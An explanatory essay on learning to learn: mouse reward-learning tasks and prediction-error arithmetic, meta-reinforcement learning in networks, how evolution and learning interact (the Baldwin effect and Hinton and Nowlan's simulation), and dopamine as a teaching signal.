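# Learned learning in the brain and the question of who the agent is

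## What it means to learn how to learn

Learning to learn, also called meta-learning, is improvement in how a system learns, beyond improvement at any single task. A programmer who knows several languages picks up the next one faster, partly because she has learned what to look for in a language. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) traces the concept to the psychologist Harry Harlow, who described it in 1949. Machine-learning engineers now produce the effect deliberately by training networks on many related tasks.

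Learning to learn may run several layers deep in animals. Natural selection gave brains their basic ways of learning, and some of these seem to build faster ones within an animal's lifetime. Such an animal is a learned learner, a system whose way of learning came from an earlier process of learning or selection. Philosophers and neuroscientists therefore face the question of which part of the system, if any, is the agent, meaning the thing that has the goals and acts.

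### A mouse with two spouts

Hattori and colleagues kept mice short of water and held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts. On every trial a light came on for about two seconds, a tone sounded, and the mouse licked left or right. If the chosen spout held a reward, the mouse got about two microlitres of water. The experimenters loaded one spout with 60 percent probability and the other with 10 percent (in some stretches, 52.5 and 17.5). They changed the odds every 60 to 80 trials without signalling the change. Other laboratories run similar tasks. The one in *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* uses an odour instead of a tone and keeps the odds fixed for 40 to 100 trials.

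Suppose the left spout has been good for seventy trials and then goes mostly dry. After some unrewarded licks, the mouse moves to the right spout. There are several candidates for what adapted. Past generations supplied the thirst, the licking and the capacity to connect an act with its result, but the mouse's lineage did not change in those few minutes. The mouse's synapses, the connections between its neurons, may have strengthened or weakened a little after each lick, a kind of lasting change that neuroscientists call plasticity. Or the connections may have stayed the same while the neurons' ongoing activity carried a running tally from one trial to the next, which is activity-based learning.

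There is also a slower change that a single switch does not reveal. In Hattori and colleagues' experiment, the mice's choices in early sessions depended only weakly on which spout had given water in the last few trials. Over weeks of training that dependence grew, and then the way the mice used past rewards stabilized. Each mouse learned many times where the water currently was, but it also learned, once and gradually, how much the last few licks should count towards the next one, and this gradual learning is the learning to learn.

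Mice can carry such gains to new problems too. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, mice worked through a series of problems with the same structure, in which they poked one port to start a trial and then chose between two others. They made fewer out-of-order pokes from one problem to the next and kept improving long after the first. This result is consistent with learning to learn but does not prove it, because lights on the ports may have helped the mice while each problem was new.

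### The arithmetic of one lick

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards, where nobody demonstrates the right action and the learner finds out by trying. The standard account begins with a value, written V, which is the learner's estimate of how much reward to expect from a given situation or action. After each outcome the learner compares what it got with what it expected. The difference is the reward prediction error:

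δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value the learner had assigned beforehand, and V(next) is the value of the situation in which it now finds itself. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, offers three readings of it: the animal may simply care less about later rewards, the situation may end before they arrive, or the discount may just be a device that makes the estimates less noisy. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

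V ← V + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. A procedure like this one, by which experience changes later behaviour, is a learning rule.

A mouse values the left spout at 0.5, licks it once and gets water, which counts as a reward of 1. It expects no further reward, so the term γV(next) is zero and the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The new value is 0.55 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.75 with a learning rate of 0.5. If the spout had been dry, the value would have fallen to 0.45 at the lower rate or 0.25 at the higher one.

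Repeating the update makes V a weighted average of past rewards, with less weight on older ones. A reward from k licks ago has weight α(1 − α)^k. At a learning rate of 0.1, the latest reward has weight 0.1 and one from ten licks earlier has about 0.035. At 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and less than 0.001. The higher rate lets the learner notice sooner when a spout gets worse, but it also makes the learner overreact. Two dry licks in a row lower its estimate of a good spout from 0.6 to 0.15, even though a spout that gives a reward 60 percent of the time produces two dry licks in a row about one time in six.

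The term γV(next) matters when events come in sequence. Suppose the light that opens each trial has a value of 0 at first and the lick that follows has a value of 0.5. The light brings no water itself, so with γ at 1 the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the light gains some value. Over many trials, the prediction moves back from the water to the earliest reliable sign of it. Jensen shows this in a simulation and points to a similar pattern in the firing of dopamine neurons, the observation behind the theory that dopamine is the brain's prediction error.

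The learner also needs a rule for turning values into choices. A mouse that always licked the higher-valued spout would never find out if the other one improved, and Jensen notes that purely greedy learners can perform badly for this reason. A common remedy is to choose each option with probability proportional to exp(βV), where a larger β means a stricter preference for the better option. With values of 0.6 and 0.1 and a β of 5, the mouse would choose the better spout about 92 percent of the time and the other spout the rest of the time.

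### Outer and inner processes

The update formula does not specify where the animal stores V. Hattori and colleagues trained artificial networks on the two-spout task, holding all the connection strengths fixed through each session of 500 choices and adjusting them only between sessions. After a few hundred sessions, the networks could follow the good spout from trial to trial with their connections frozen, using activity that circulated among their units. Standard reinforcement-learning formulas fitted the choices of both the networks and the mice well, so a good fit to behaviour cannot show whether the learning from lick to lick lies in synapses or in activity. The question is also unresolved in people. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* places fast learning presumably in activity and slow learning in connection weights, but its experiment could not determine the location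 of either.

The networks do show that one learning process can produce another. A slower outer process shapes a learner, and a faster inner process of learning results. Engineers call these the "outer loop" and "inner loop", and when both are forms of reinforcement learning, they call the arrangement meta-reinforcement learning. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the outer loop as the process that sets a network's weights, and the inner loop as learning that runs in the network's activity and can continue once the weights are frozen. Under this definition, the inner loop can have very different properties from the process that made it. The paper's experiment relied on this, using plain trial-and-error training in the hope of getting an inner process that reasons about cause and effect. The two loops can also belong to different branches of machine learning.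 *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes systems in which the outer loop is supervised training, where the network receives the right answers, and the inner loop that emerges is reinforcement learning.

DeepMind's *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, the AI laboratory's summary of one such theory, describes people as learning about particular examples over short periods and learning the abstract skills or rules a task requires over longer ones. This would help explain why a person can grasp the basics of an unfamiliar video game in minutes.

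"Outer" and "inner" are relative terms. Plasticity is an inner process with respect to evolution, which produced it, and an outer process with respect to any activity-based learning that it produces. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes learning processes as often nested in this way, with slow ones making the faster ones more efficient. For animals and people the main layers are these:

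| Layer | What changes | Over what time | What decides which changes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Inherited traits, among them thirst and the brain's learning rules | Many generations | Whether a difference in design leads to more reproduction |
| Plasticity | Connections between neurons | Minutes to months | The learning rules, for example one that depends on reward prediction error |
| Neural activity | Patterns of firing, while connections stay fixed | Fractions of a second to minutes | The existing connections, which determine how each outcome alters the pattern |
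| Culture | Skills and practices that individuals pass to one another | Days to many generations | Whom people copy, what they teach and what they abandon |

The times in the table are approximate, and the rows are less clearly separated than they look. Hattori and colleagues suggest that plasticity may run at different speeds in different brain areas, or even within one area, which would give an animal more than two timescales of reinforcement learning. Culture contributes a great deal to a human child's learning but little to that of a mouse at a spout.

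Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that differences in how many offspring individuals leave count as natural selection only when they result from differences in design. A mouse with an unusual learning rate may have many descendants because it was born in a full granary, but that doesn't make its learning rate an adaptation.

### Being shaped by a criterion and pursuing it

Suppose that the mouse moves to the right spout through activity-based learning, that plasticity built this ability over weeks of training, and that evolution built the plasticity. The resulting learner now adapts by itself. Whose goals is it pursuing when it licks? The lick could serve the spread of the mouse's genes, the collection of reward, or simply the mouse's desire for water.

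These answers conflict less than they seem to if we distinguish between shaping a system and being pursued by it. A criterion *shapes* a system if it determined which of the system's earlier changes lasted. A system *pursues* a criterion if it uses that criterion to choose what to do now, and would act differently if it learned that its current course no longer served the criterion. Reproduction shaped the mouse's thirst, but it does not follow that anything in the mouse keeps track of reproduction.

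LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who made this point by describing organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Organisms carry out the routines that selection left them. Selection works only through what an animal inherits, so it can't adjust one animal's behaviour to suit a particular situation. In the wiki's example, if human taste buds maximized fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

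Executing instructions and pursuing a goal can be two descriptions of the same process. A chess program only executes instructions, but it still makes sense to describe it as trying to win, because it finds another route to checkmate when the opponent blocks the first. Taste buds make no comparable adjustment to serve fitness when the food supply changes, so the same reasoning does not justify describing them as pursuing fitness.

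Similarly, behaviour trained by reward can fail to earn the most reward. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice turned a wheel left or right for rewards whose odds switched in blocks. They tended to repeat their last choice even when this earned them less reward, though they were quicker when they repeated. Hattori and colleagues' task provides a subtler example. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it, so a spout that loads with 10 percent probability on each trial has a 61 percent chance of holding water by the ninth trial after the last visit (1 − 0.9^9). That is slightly better than the 60 percent chance at a richer spout that the mouse has just emptied, so occasionally visiting the poorer spout increases total reward. The artificial networks developed a habit of alternating, which exploits this feature,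 but the mice showed no sign of doing so.

This does not show that the mice lack water as a goal. An investor can want money and still choose badly, and a mouse may want water without having worked out how the spouts load. The networks' better score also does not show that they pursue reward more truly than mice do. Changes in their connections installed the alternation, and with the connections frozen, the networks might well keep alternating after it stopped earning reward. A better test of whether a learner pursues reward would be to change the situation so that the trained habit no longer earns it, let the learner discover this, and watch whether it changes course.

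The ordinary switch from one spout to the other is already a small test of that sort. The mouse passes it for water, because it goes elsewhere when the left spout dries up, so water is a more plausible goal for the mouse than descendants. Whether the goal belongs to the whole animal or to some process inside it still depends on what one requires of an agent. The update rule is a poor candidate for having that goal, because it reduces prediction errors, and a spout that never gives water produces no error if its value is exactly zero.

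## How evolution and learning shape each other

The mouse in front of the two spouts inherited its thirst, but it had to learn which spout was good on a particular afternoon. Genes lay out a nervous system in outline and experience refines it because, according to *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, an animal's surroundings contain more information than its genes can represent. Genes can still influence learning. In terms of the update formula, they can fix which events count as reward, how strongly an outcome changes the value of one kind of cue compared with another, and the learning rule itself.

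### Associations that come easily

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling published an experiment on which associations rats learn. The rats drank sweet water from a spout that also set off a light and a noise. Afterwards some rats got an electric shock, while others became ill from a dose of X-rays. Garcia (1981) recounts that the shocked rats avoided the "bright, noisy" water but not the sweet water, while the rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the bright, noisy water. After several journals rejected the paper, the experimenters repeated the test with hungry rats and food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats learned to avoid a pellet's size after a shock and its taste after illness.

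The crossed result rules out the simplest explanations. If rats noticed tastes more than lights, they would also have learned to associate taste with shock more readily than light with shock. If illness were a harsher punishment than shock, it would have made the rats avoid the lights as well. A single learning rate for every cue and outcome cannot produce this pattern, because the rate has to be high for taste followed by illness and low for taste followed by shock. Rats can also connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later, a delay at which other kinds of learning generally fail. Psychologists call this kind of bias prepared learning.

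The evolutionary explanation is that bad food usually has a taste but seldom comes with flashing lights, so ancestors with this bias ate less poison. This is plausible, but an adult rat has also eaten many meals, and that experience might account for some of the bias. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) tested the evolutionary explanation directly by breeding fruit flies for 40 generations. They paired quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid, with colours and odours, and varied the reliability of each pairing between populations. Where odour had reliably signalled quinine and colour had not, the descendants learned about odour more readily and about colour less readily. Selection can therefore produce prepared learning within a few dozen generations, which makes the evolutionary explanation for Garcia's rats more plausible, although their bias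 may have a different history.

### Rewards that stand in for fitness

Reinforcement learning cannot start unless something already counts as reward. Psychologists call inherited rewards primary. A secondary reward, such as the light at the start of the mouse's trials, gets its value by predicting a primary one. Reproductive success would make a very poor primary reward because it comes late and rarely. A mouse with no earlier reward would die of thirst before having its first litter.

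A rat tastes sweetness immediately, and in its natural diet sweetness usually comes with calories. Saccharin tastes sweet but passes through the body chemically unchanged. *Reward value of a non-nutritive sweet taste* (Sheffield and Roby, 1950) showed that hungry rats would still learn when the reward was saccharin. They did not lose interest when the sweetness repeatedly failed to bring nourishment, as they should have if it were only a secondary reward. In a 1967 experiment by Valenstein, well-fed rats preferred a 3 percent glucose solution to saccharin, but during 30 days of restricted food they preferred the saccharin. He noted that this does not always happen, and that when it does, the preference may cause rats to starve unnecessarily.

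Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, later found that taste alone was enough to make animals prefer a solution and drink more of it, but that it reinforced behaviour much less than taste with nutrition. Animals worked harder over time for sucrose but not for saccharin. Swithers and Davidson propose that rats use sweetness to predict calories, and that saccharin can make this prediction less reliable. In their experiment, rats given a sweet taste without calories went on to eat more and gain more weight than rats given one with calories. Sweetness therefore looks like an inherited reward whose strength depends partly on what the body later gets from the food, though a hungry rat that works for saccharin is still working for something that does not improve its fitness.

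### Searching for the best reward

Saccharin might suggest that selection aims at rewarding fitness itself and falls short. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that even the best reward can differ from fitness. They separated two things that are easy to confuse. A fitness function scores an agent's whole life, and a reward function tells the agent's learning rule, moment by moment, what to count as good. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness on average:

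r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one life spent learning with reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over the environments the agent might find itself in and the chance events in each.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between environments. Fitness went up by one for each time step the agent was not hungry, and eating prevented hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and ran each agent for 75,000 steps.

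The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less reward when it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized hungry agents for being thirsty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agents drank so much that they ate too little.

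In principle, the agents could have learned the value of water without a penalty for thirst, because the term γV(next) can carry value back from food to the drink that made eating possible. With the penalty, no agent had to learn this from scratch. The water's corner varied between environments, so each agent had to learn its location within its lifetime.

The second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food sat in two boxes and escaped soon after a box was opened, so an agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 candidate reward functions made it less unpleasant to be hungry beside a half-open box than to be hungry otherwise. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes throughout the foodless period and could eat as soon as food appeared, while agents with the best fitness-based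 reward still had to learn then that boxes were worth opening.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, connects this result to real animals. In 1950 Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that it brings rewards. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in such motives as primary rewards. In their view, curiosity and hunger differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproduction.

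The optimal reward cannot do worse than the fitness-based one, because the fitness-based one is among the candidates. Its win was therefore expected, and the interesting result is the form it took. Singh and colleagues found it by testing every reward function on a list, without mutation or inheritance. Their experiments show which rewards selection would favour if they arose, but not whether an evolving population would find them.

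### The Baldwin effect

Learning can influence evolution in turn. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued for this in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), and it is now called the Baldwin effect. Suppose every animal in a population benefits from the same skill and must learn it. Some inherit traits that let them learn it with less practice. They leave more offspring, so over many generations the skill can become partly or wholly innate. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, quotes a version by the biologist John Maynard Smith, which adds the conditions that individuals must differ genetically in their capacity to learn and that the best thing to learn must stay the same.

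The Baldwin effect is distinct from the inheritance proposed by Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, though the two can look alike. In Lamarck's theory, changes that an organism acquires during its life pass directly to its offspring. In the Baldwin effect, a parent that masters a skill passes on only the genes it was born with, and practice affects the next generation by influencing which parents breed. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) points out that Lamarckian inheritance would also face a severe computational problem. It would have to work backwards from a learned skill to the genetic change that would produce it through development and learning, which would be difficult because the relation between genes and skills is so complex.

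Conrad Waddington's idea of genetic assimilation is closer to the Baldwin effect. In genetic assimilation, a trait that at first appears only in response to the environment comes, after selection, to appear without that trigger. In the 1950s Waddington exposed fly pupae to heat, bred from the flies whose wings then lacked a cross-vein, and eventually got flies that lacked it without any heat. The process involved no learning, and the missing vein did not benefit the flies. The Baldwin effect includes an earlier step, which Houghton describes in *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), where learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

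### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

Hinton and Nowlan built a simulation to measure how much difference that step could make. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2^20 patterns of connections, about a million, is of any use. There is one gene for each connection. A gene comes in three forms, or alleles. The allele 1 sets the connection correctly, 0 sets it wrongly, and "?" leaves a switch for learning to set. (Hinton and Nowlan define 1 as "present" and 0 as "absent", but nothing is lost by letting the good network be all 1s.)

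The simulation then runs as follows:

1. The program creates 1,000 organisms and fills each gene at random, with a 25 percent chance of 1, a 25 percent chance of 0 and a 50 percent chance of "?".
2. Each organism sets all its "?" switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits the good network. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed.
3. Its fitness is 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials it had left when it succeeded. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one that is born with the good network has a fitness of 20.
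4. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Each child gets a mixture of two parents' original genes, with every "?" still a "?", and the process repeats.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the average fitness of organisms with no wrong alleles. An organism with ten "?" alleles has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, so its chance of succeeding within 1,000 trials is 1 − (1023/1024)^1000, or about 62 percent. An organism with five has a 1 in 32 chance on each trial and takes 32 trials on average to succeed. The last column below is derived from Harvey's figures.

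| Number of "?" alleles (the rest correct) | Chance of success within 1,000 trials | Average fitness | Gain in fitness from turning one "?" into a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 | 48% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.39 | 1.6% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 19.96 | 0.2% |

Without learning, an organism with 19 of the 20 genes correct would do no better than one with none, so evolution could find the good network only by chance. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack. With learning, among organisms with no wrong genes, those with more correct genes do better, so selection can favor organisms that are closer to the good network.

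The population changes slowly at first. Only about three of the first thousand organisms have no wrong alleles (0.75^20 is roughly 0.003). These have about 13 "?" alleles on average, and an organism with 13 succeeds only about one time in nine. Belew explains that a successful organism usually mates with an ordinary one, and their offspring inherit a wrong allele. The population changes quickly only once the descendants of successful organisms begin to mate with each other. In Harvey's runs, this typically happened between the fifth and fifteenth generations. Wrong alleles then disappeared fast, and correct ones replaced many of the "?" alleles.

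When Hinton and Nowlan switched learning off, evolution never solved the problem. The good network was hard to find, and mating broke it up again. Without learning, an organism with the good network had fewer than one equally good child on average, so the network would have died out. Learning raised that average above one, because a child missing some of the correct genes could make up for them by practice.

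Twenty generations of this population contain 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so possible networks. But those organisms may make up to 20 million learning trials between them, many more than a blind search through every network would need. Learning therefore saves resources only if a trial uses much less than producing an organism does. That is a fair assumption for most animals, since a mouse, for example, can lick many more times than it can give birth.

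The model is deliberately extreme in other ways too, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that real genes do not correspond to single connections and that real fitness seldom depends on one perfect combination. They conclude that the Baldwin effect matters a great deal if fitness landscapes would be rough without learning, but very little if they already slope gently towards good designs. The success of evolution does not show that landscapes are smooth without learning, because the populations that evolved successfully may have had learning or some other adaptive process to smooth them.

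### Why some genes stay undecided

In Hinton and Nowlan's graph of the simulation, a little under half the alleles are still "?" rather than 1 when the curve flattens. They attribute this to weak selection, since an organism with few "?" alleles left soon learns the right settings anyway. Belew calculated that in a population where everyone has six "?" alleles, an organism with five would have only about 3 percent more offspring. His own runs levelled off at around 30 percent "?", and he expected the remaining "?" alleles to disappear very slowly.

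Harvey disagreed that the share of undecided alleles ("?") would keep falling towards zero. He ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations each, and between 6 and 20 percent of the alleles were still undecided at the end. In 19 of the runs, at least one gene had become "?" in every organism. The simulation had no mutation, so a 1 could not reappear at that position, and the share of "?" could not fall to zero.

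Harvey gives two causes. The first is hitch-hiking. The first successful organism has so many descendants that half or more of the population's genes may come from it within ten generations, and any "?" it carried spreads along with its correct genes. The second is genetic drift, the random variation in who reproduces, which can then spread the "?" to the whole population. Suppose 300 of 1,000 organisms still have a "?" at one position and have every other gene correct. Selection for the 1 would remove less than half a copy of the "?" per generation on average, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 14 in either direction. Harvey's explanation is better than Belew's on this point because it accounts for genes that become permanently undecided. Harvey could not explain why Hinton and Nowlan's figure was so much higher than his, but suggested that a quirk of programming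 or their hand-drawn graph might be responsible.

### Inheriting a way to judge success

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms stop guessing when they hit the good network, so their genes must also give them the ability to recognize it. Hinton and Nowlan accept that this ability has to come before the Baldwin effect, and they infer that some features that genes now specify may once have been goals of an organism's ancestors. An ancestor would have kept trying until it reached a result that its descendants are now born with. In the terms of the previous section, a goal that animals pursued can become a routine that their descendants merely execute.

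In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated animals whose way of judging success could also evolve. Each animal inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, rated how good the animal's current situation was. The action network chose what to do, and learning could change its inherited settings. An animal became more likely to repeat an action if the rating rose afterward and less likely if it fell. The animals received no outside feedback on their actions, and natural selection alone determined which evaluation networks lasted. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of them.

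The learning signal was V(next) − V(now), the prediction error without the reward term. Singh and colleagues therefore describe Ackley and Littman as evolving secondary rewards directly, whereas they themselves searched for primary rewards. Even flawless learning can harm one of Ackley and Littman's animals. If it inherits a network that rates places near predators highly, learning better will get it eaten sooner.

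### When learning speeds evolution, and when it slows it

Selection responds to proportional differences in fitness, so learning speeds up the evolution of an innate trait when it widens those differences and slows evolution when it narrows them. For example, without practice, one bird might open 40 percent of the mussels it tries and another 50 percent, so the second gets 25 percent more food. If a week of practice brings both birds to 90 percent, the genetic difference between them no longer affects how much food they get, and selection cannot act on it. If practice instead helps only birds that already succeed fairly often, it might raise the second bird to 90 percent and leave the first at 40. The second then gets more than twice as much food, and its genes spread faster than they would without learning.

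In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning gives value to the first correct genes, which would have had none on their own. It also reduces the value of the last correct gene, from multiplying fitness by twenty to raising it by 0.2 percent. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* reports simulations in which evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. Selection had few differences to act on when networks learned too little, and when they learned too much, they all performed well whatever their genes.

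Genes are unlikely to replace learning if the right answer keeps changing. Hinton and Nowlan treat this as a separate reason for learning to evolve, since the Baldwin effect concerns the predictable parts of an environment. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, used a changing environment to breed better learners. They let flies choose between two fruit-flavoured jellies, one of which contained quinine. Some hours later they offered both flavours without quinine and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not contained it earlier. They changed which fruit carried the quinine between generations, so an inborn liking for one fruit would not have helped for long.

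From about the fifteenth of 51 generations, the flies were markedly good at avoiding the flavour that had earlier been bitter. They also did better with new flavours, so they had not simply evolved a response to two particular fruits. Mery and Kawecki traced the improvement to both faster learning and better memory. Selection had changed how the flies learned, but each generation still had to learn which jelly to avoid.

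However, a changing world does not always favour learning. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), Dunlap and Stephens bred flies for 30 generations, separately varying how predictable the best choice was and how reliably a fly's experience indicated it. Some combinations selected for learning and others against it. Learning benefits a fly when the best choice differs between generations but early experience points to the right one. If experience is misleading, a fixed preference can work better.

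Learning also has disadvantages. A learner makes mistakes that an animal with the right instinct would avoid, and it spends time on practice, the only disadvantage included in Hinton and Nowlan's formula. It also needs a nervous system capable of learning, even when there is nothing to learn. Mery and Kawecki measured a disadvantage of this last kind in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003). They selected fly populations for learning, and the larvae of the improved learners competed less well for scarce food than larvae from unselected populations. Crossing the selected populations with one another did not remove this disadvantage, so inbreeding did not cause it.

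## Dopamine as an evolved teaching signal

An animal can use the update rule V ← V + αδ only if something carries the error δ to the synapses that need to change. In mammals the main candidate is dopamine, a neuromodulator (a chemical that alters the way many neurons respond or learn). The neurons that release it are few and sit mostly in the midbrain, but their fibres spread widely, so one burst of activity can affect learning in many places at once.

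### From the reward to the cue

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the firing of dopamine neurons in macaques with the prediction error from reinforcement learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 percent of the neurons in those experiments behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts.

Suppose a tone always comes shortly before a drop of juice, the juice counts as a reward of 1, and the monkey cannot tell when the next tone will sound. With γ at 1, the errors are as follows:

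| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning | Dopamine neurons after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tone sounds | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fire more |
| The juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fire less |

The same drop of juice causes a burst in an untrained monkey and no response in a trained one, so these neurons do not simply detect juice. The changes in firing are brief. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that a burst lasts one or two tenths of a second.

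Much of the dopamine goes to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. There it alters plasticity at the synapses that carry signals from the cortex, according to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* sketches a circuit that could carry out the whole update. In this circuit, neurons in the sensory cortex respond to the tone, neurons in the lower part of the striatum represent its value, and dopamine controls how the connections between them change. The strength of those connections serves as V. A burst of dopamine after the tone strengthens them and a dip weakens them, so the next tone produces a higher or lower expectation.

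### Making rats learn about a redundant light

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out that recordings of dopamine neurons cannot show that an animal learns from its dopamine, because the neurons might only reflect learning that happens elsewhere. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) created the signal artificially when it would normally be absent, to test whether it causes learning.

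They used an effect called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light even though sugar follows it every time. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a forerunner of the update rule used here, explains this by giving both cues one shared error:

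change in V(light) = α[r − V(tone) − V(light)]

When r = 1, V(tone) = 1 and V(light) = 0, the error in brackets is zero, so the light gains no value. If dopamine carries this error, an artificial burst of dopamine when the sugar arrives should make the rat learn about the light anyway.

Steinberg and colleagues trained rats for 14 or 15 sessions to visit a port for sugar water while a sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. One group of rats had a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so laser light delivered through an optical fibre could make those neurons fire. The laser came on for one second each time these rats got sugar water. One control group received the same laser pulses but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but received the pulses between trials.

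A day later, the experimenters presented the flashing light without the sugar or the laser. On the first trial, the rats whose dopamine neurons had fired with the sugar spent more time in the port than either control group. The difference over all three test trials fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so this result is less secure than its fame suggests.

In a companion experiment with a clearer result, the experimenters stopped delivering sugar and instead stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar was due. These rats kept visiting the port more than the controls did, even the next day without stimulation. This fits the idea that the stimulation offset the dip in dopamine that would have taught them to stop.

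Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the laser worked by making the sugar more attractive. They paired stimulation with one of two equally popular flavours, and the rats did not come to prefer it. It is less clear whether the rats came to value the light itself or learned that sugar follows it. In three later experiments, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* found that cues before artificial dopamine bursts did not gain value. Rats instead associated those cues with whatever came next, including events that were not rewarding. The evidence that dopamine drives learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it teaches value.

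### Flies and bees

Dudhabhate and Costa cite studies from other laboratories that found similar signals in several species, including rats and people. Insects have chemical teaching signals too. In 1993 the neurobiologist Martin Hammer showed that stimulating a single neuron in a honeybee just after an odour could replace a sugar reward. The bee later extended its proboscis to the odour, as if expecting sugar. That neuron appears to release octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, while drug experiments in bees have linked dopamine to learning from punishment.

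Fruit flies use dopamine for both purposes. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to sugar and others to electric shock. When experimenters activate the sugar neurons while a fly smells an odour, the fly later approaches that odour. When they activate the shock neurons instead, the fly later avoids it. The dopamine acts in a brain region called the mushroom body, where it changes the synapses between neurons that respond to odours and neurons that steer behaviour. Dopamine has a similar role at the synapses between the cortex and the striatum.

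The last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. Both groups make dopamine by the same chemical route, so their ancestor very probably did too. The ancestor may also have used dopamine to learn, but the resemblance between the two groups does not prove this. Dopamine also affects movement and arousal, and the two lineages could have separately started using it for learning. Bees rely on octopamine to signal reward, which shows that the chemical used for this can differ even among insects.

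It is also uncertain whether the ancestor computed prediction errors. A neuron that fired equally for every drop of sugar, whether or not the animal expected it, could still help the animal learn which odours to approach. Flies and mammals both have a chemical signal that triggers changes at many synapses, but this does not show that they inherited the same computation.

### Errors about actions

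In the standard account, dopamine signals errors in reward prediction. But dopamine neurons send their fibres to different places, and Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found another kind of error signal in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Their mice poked a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went left or right for water according to the pitch. The experimenters tracked dopamine release using a protein that glows in the presence of dopamine.

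Dopamine in the lower striatum rose with reward and dipped without it. In the tail, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and reward had little effect. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. In its simplest form, for an action the mouse has just taken, the error is:

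action prediction error = 1 − H

Here H ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the sound predicts the action. If a mouse goes left after a low tone half the time, H might be 0.5 and the error 0.5. Once it goes left nine times in ten, the error falls to 0.1. The formula has no term for reward, so learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal already does.

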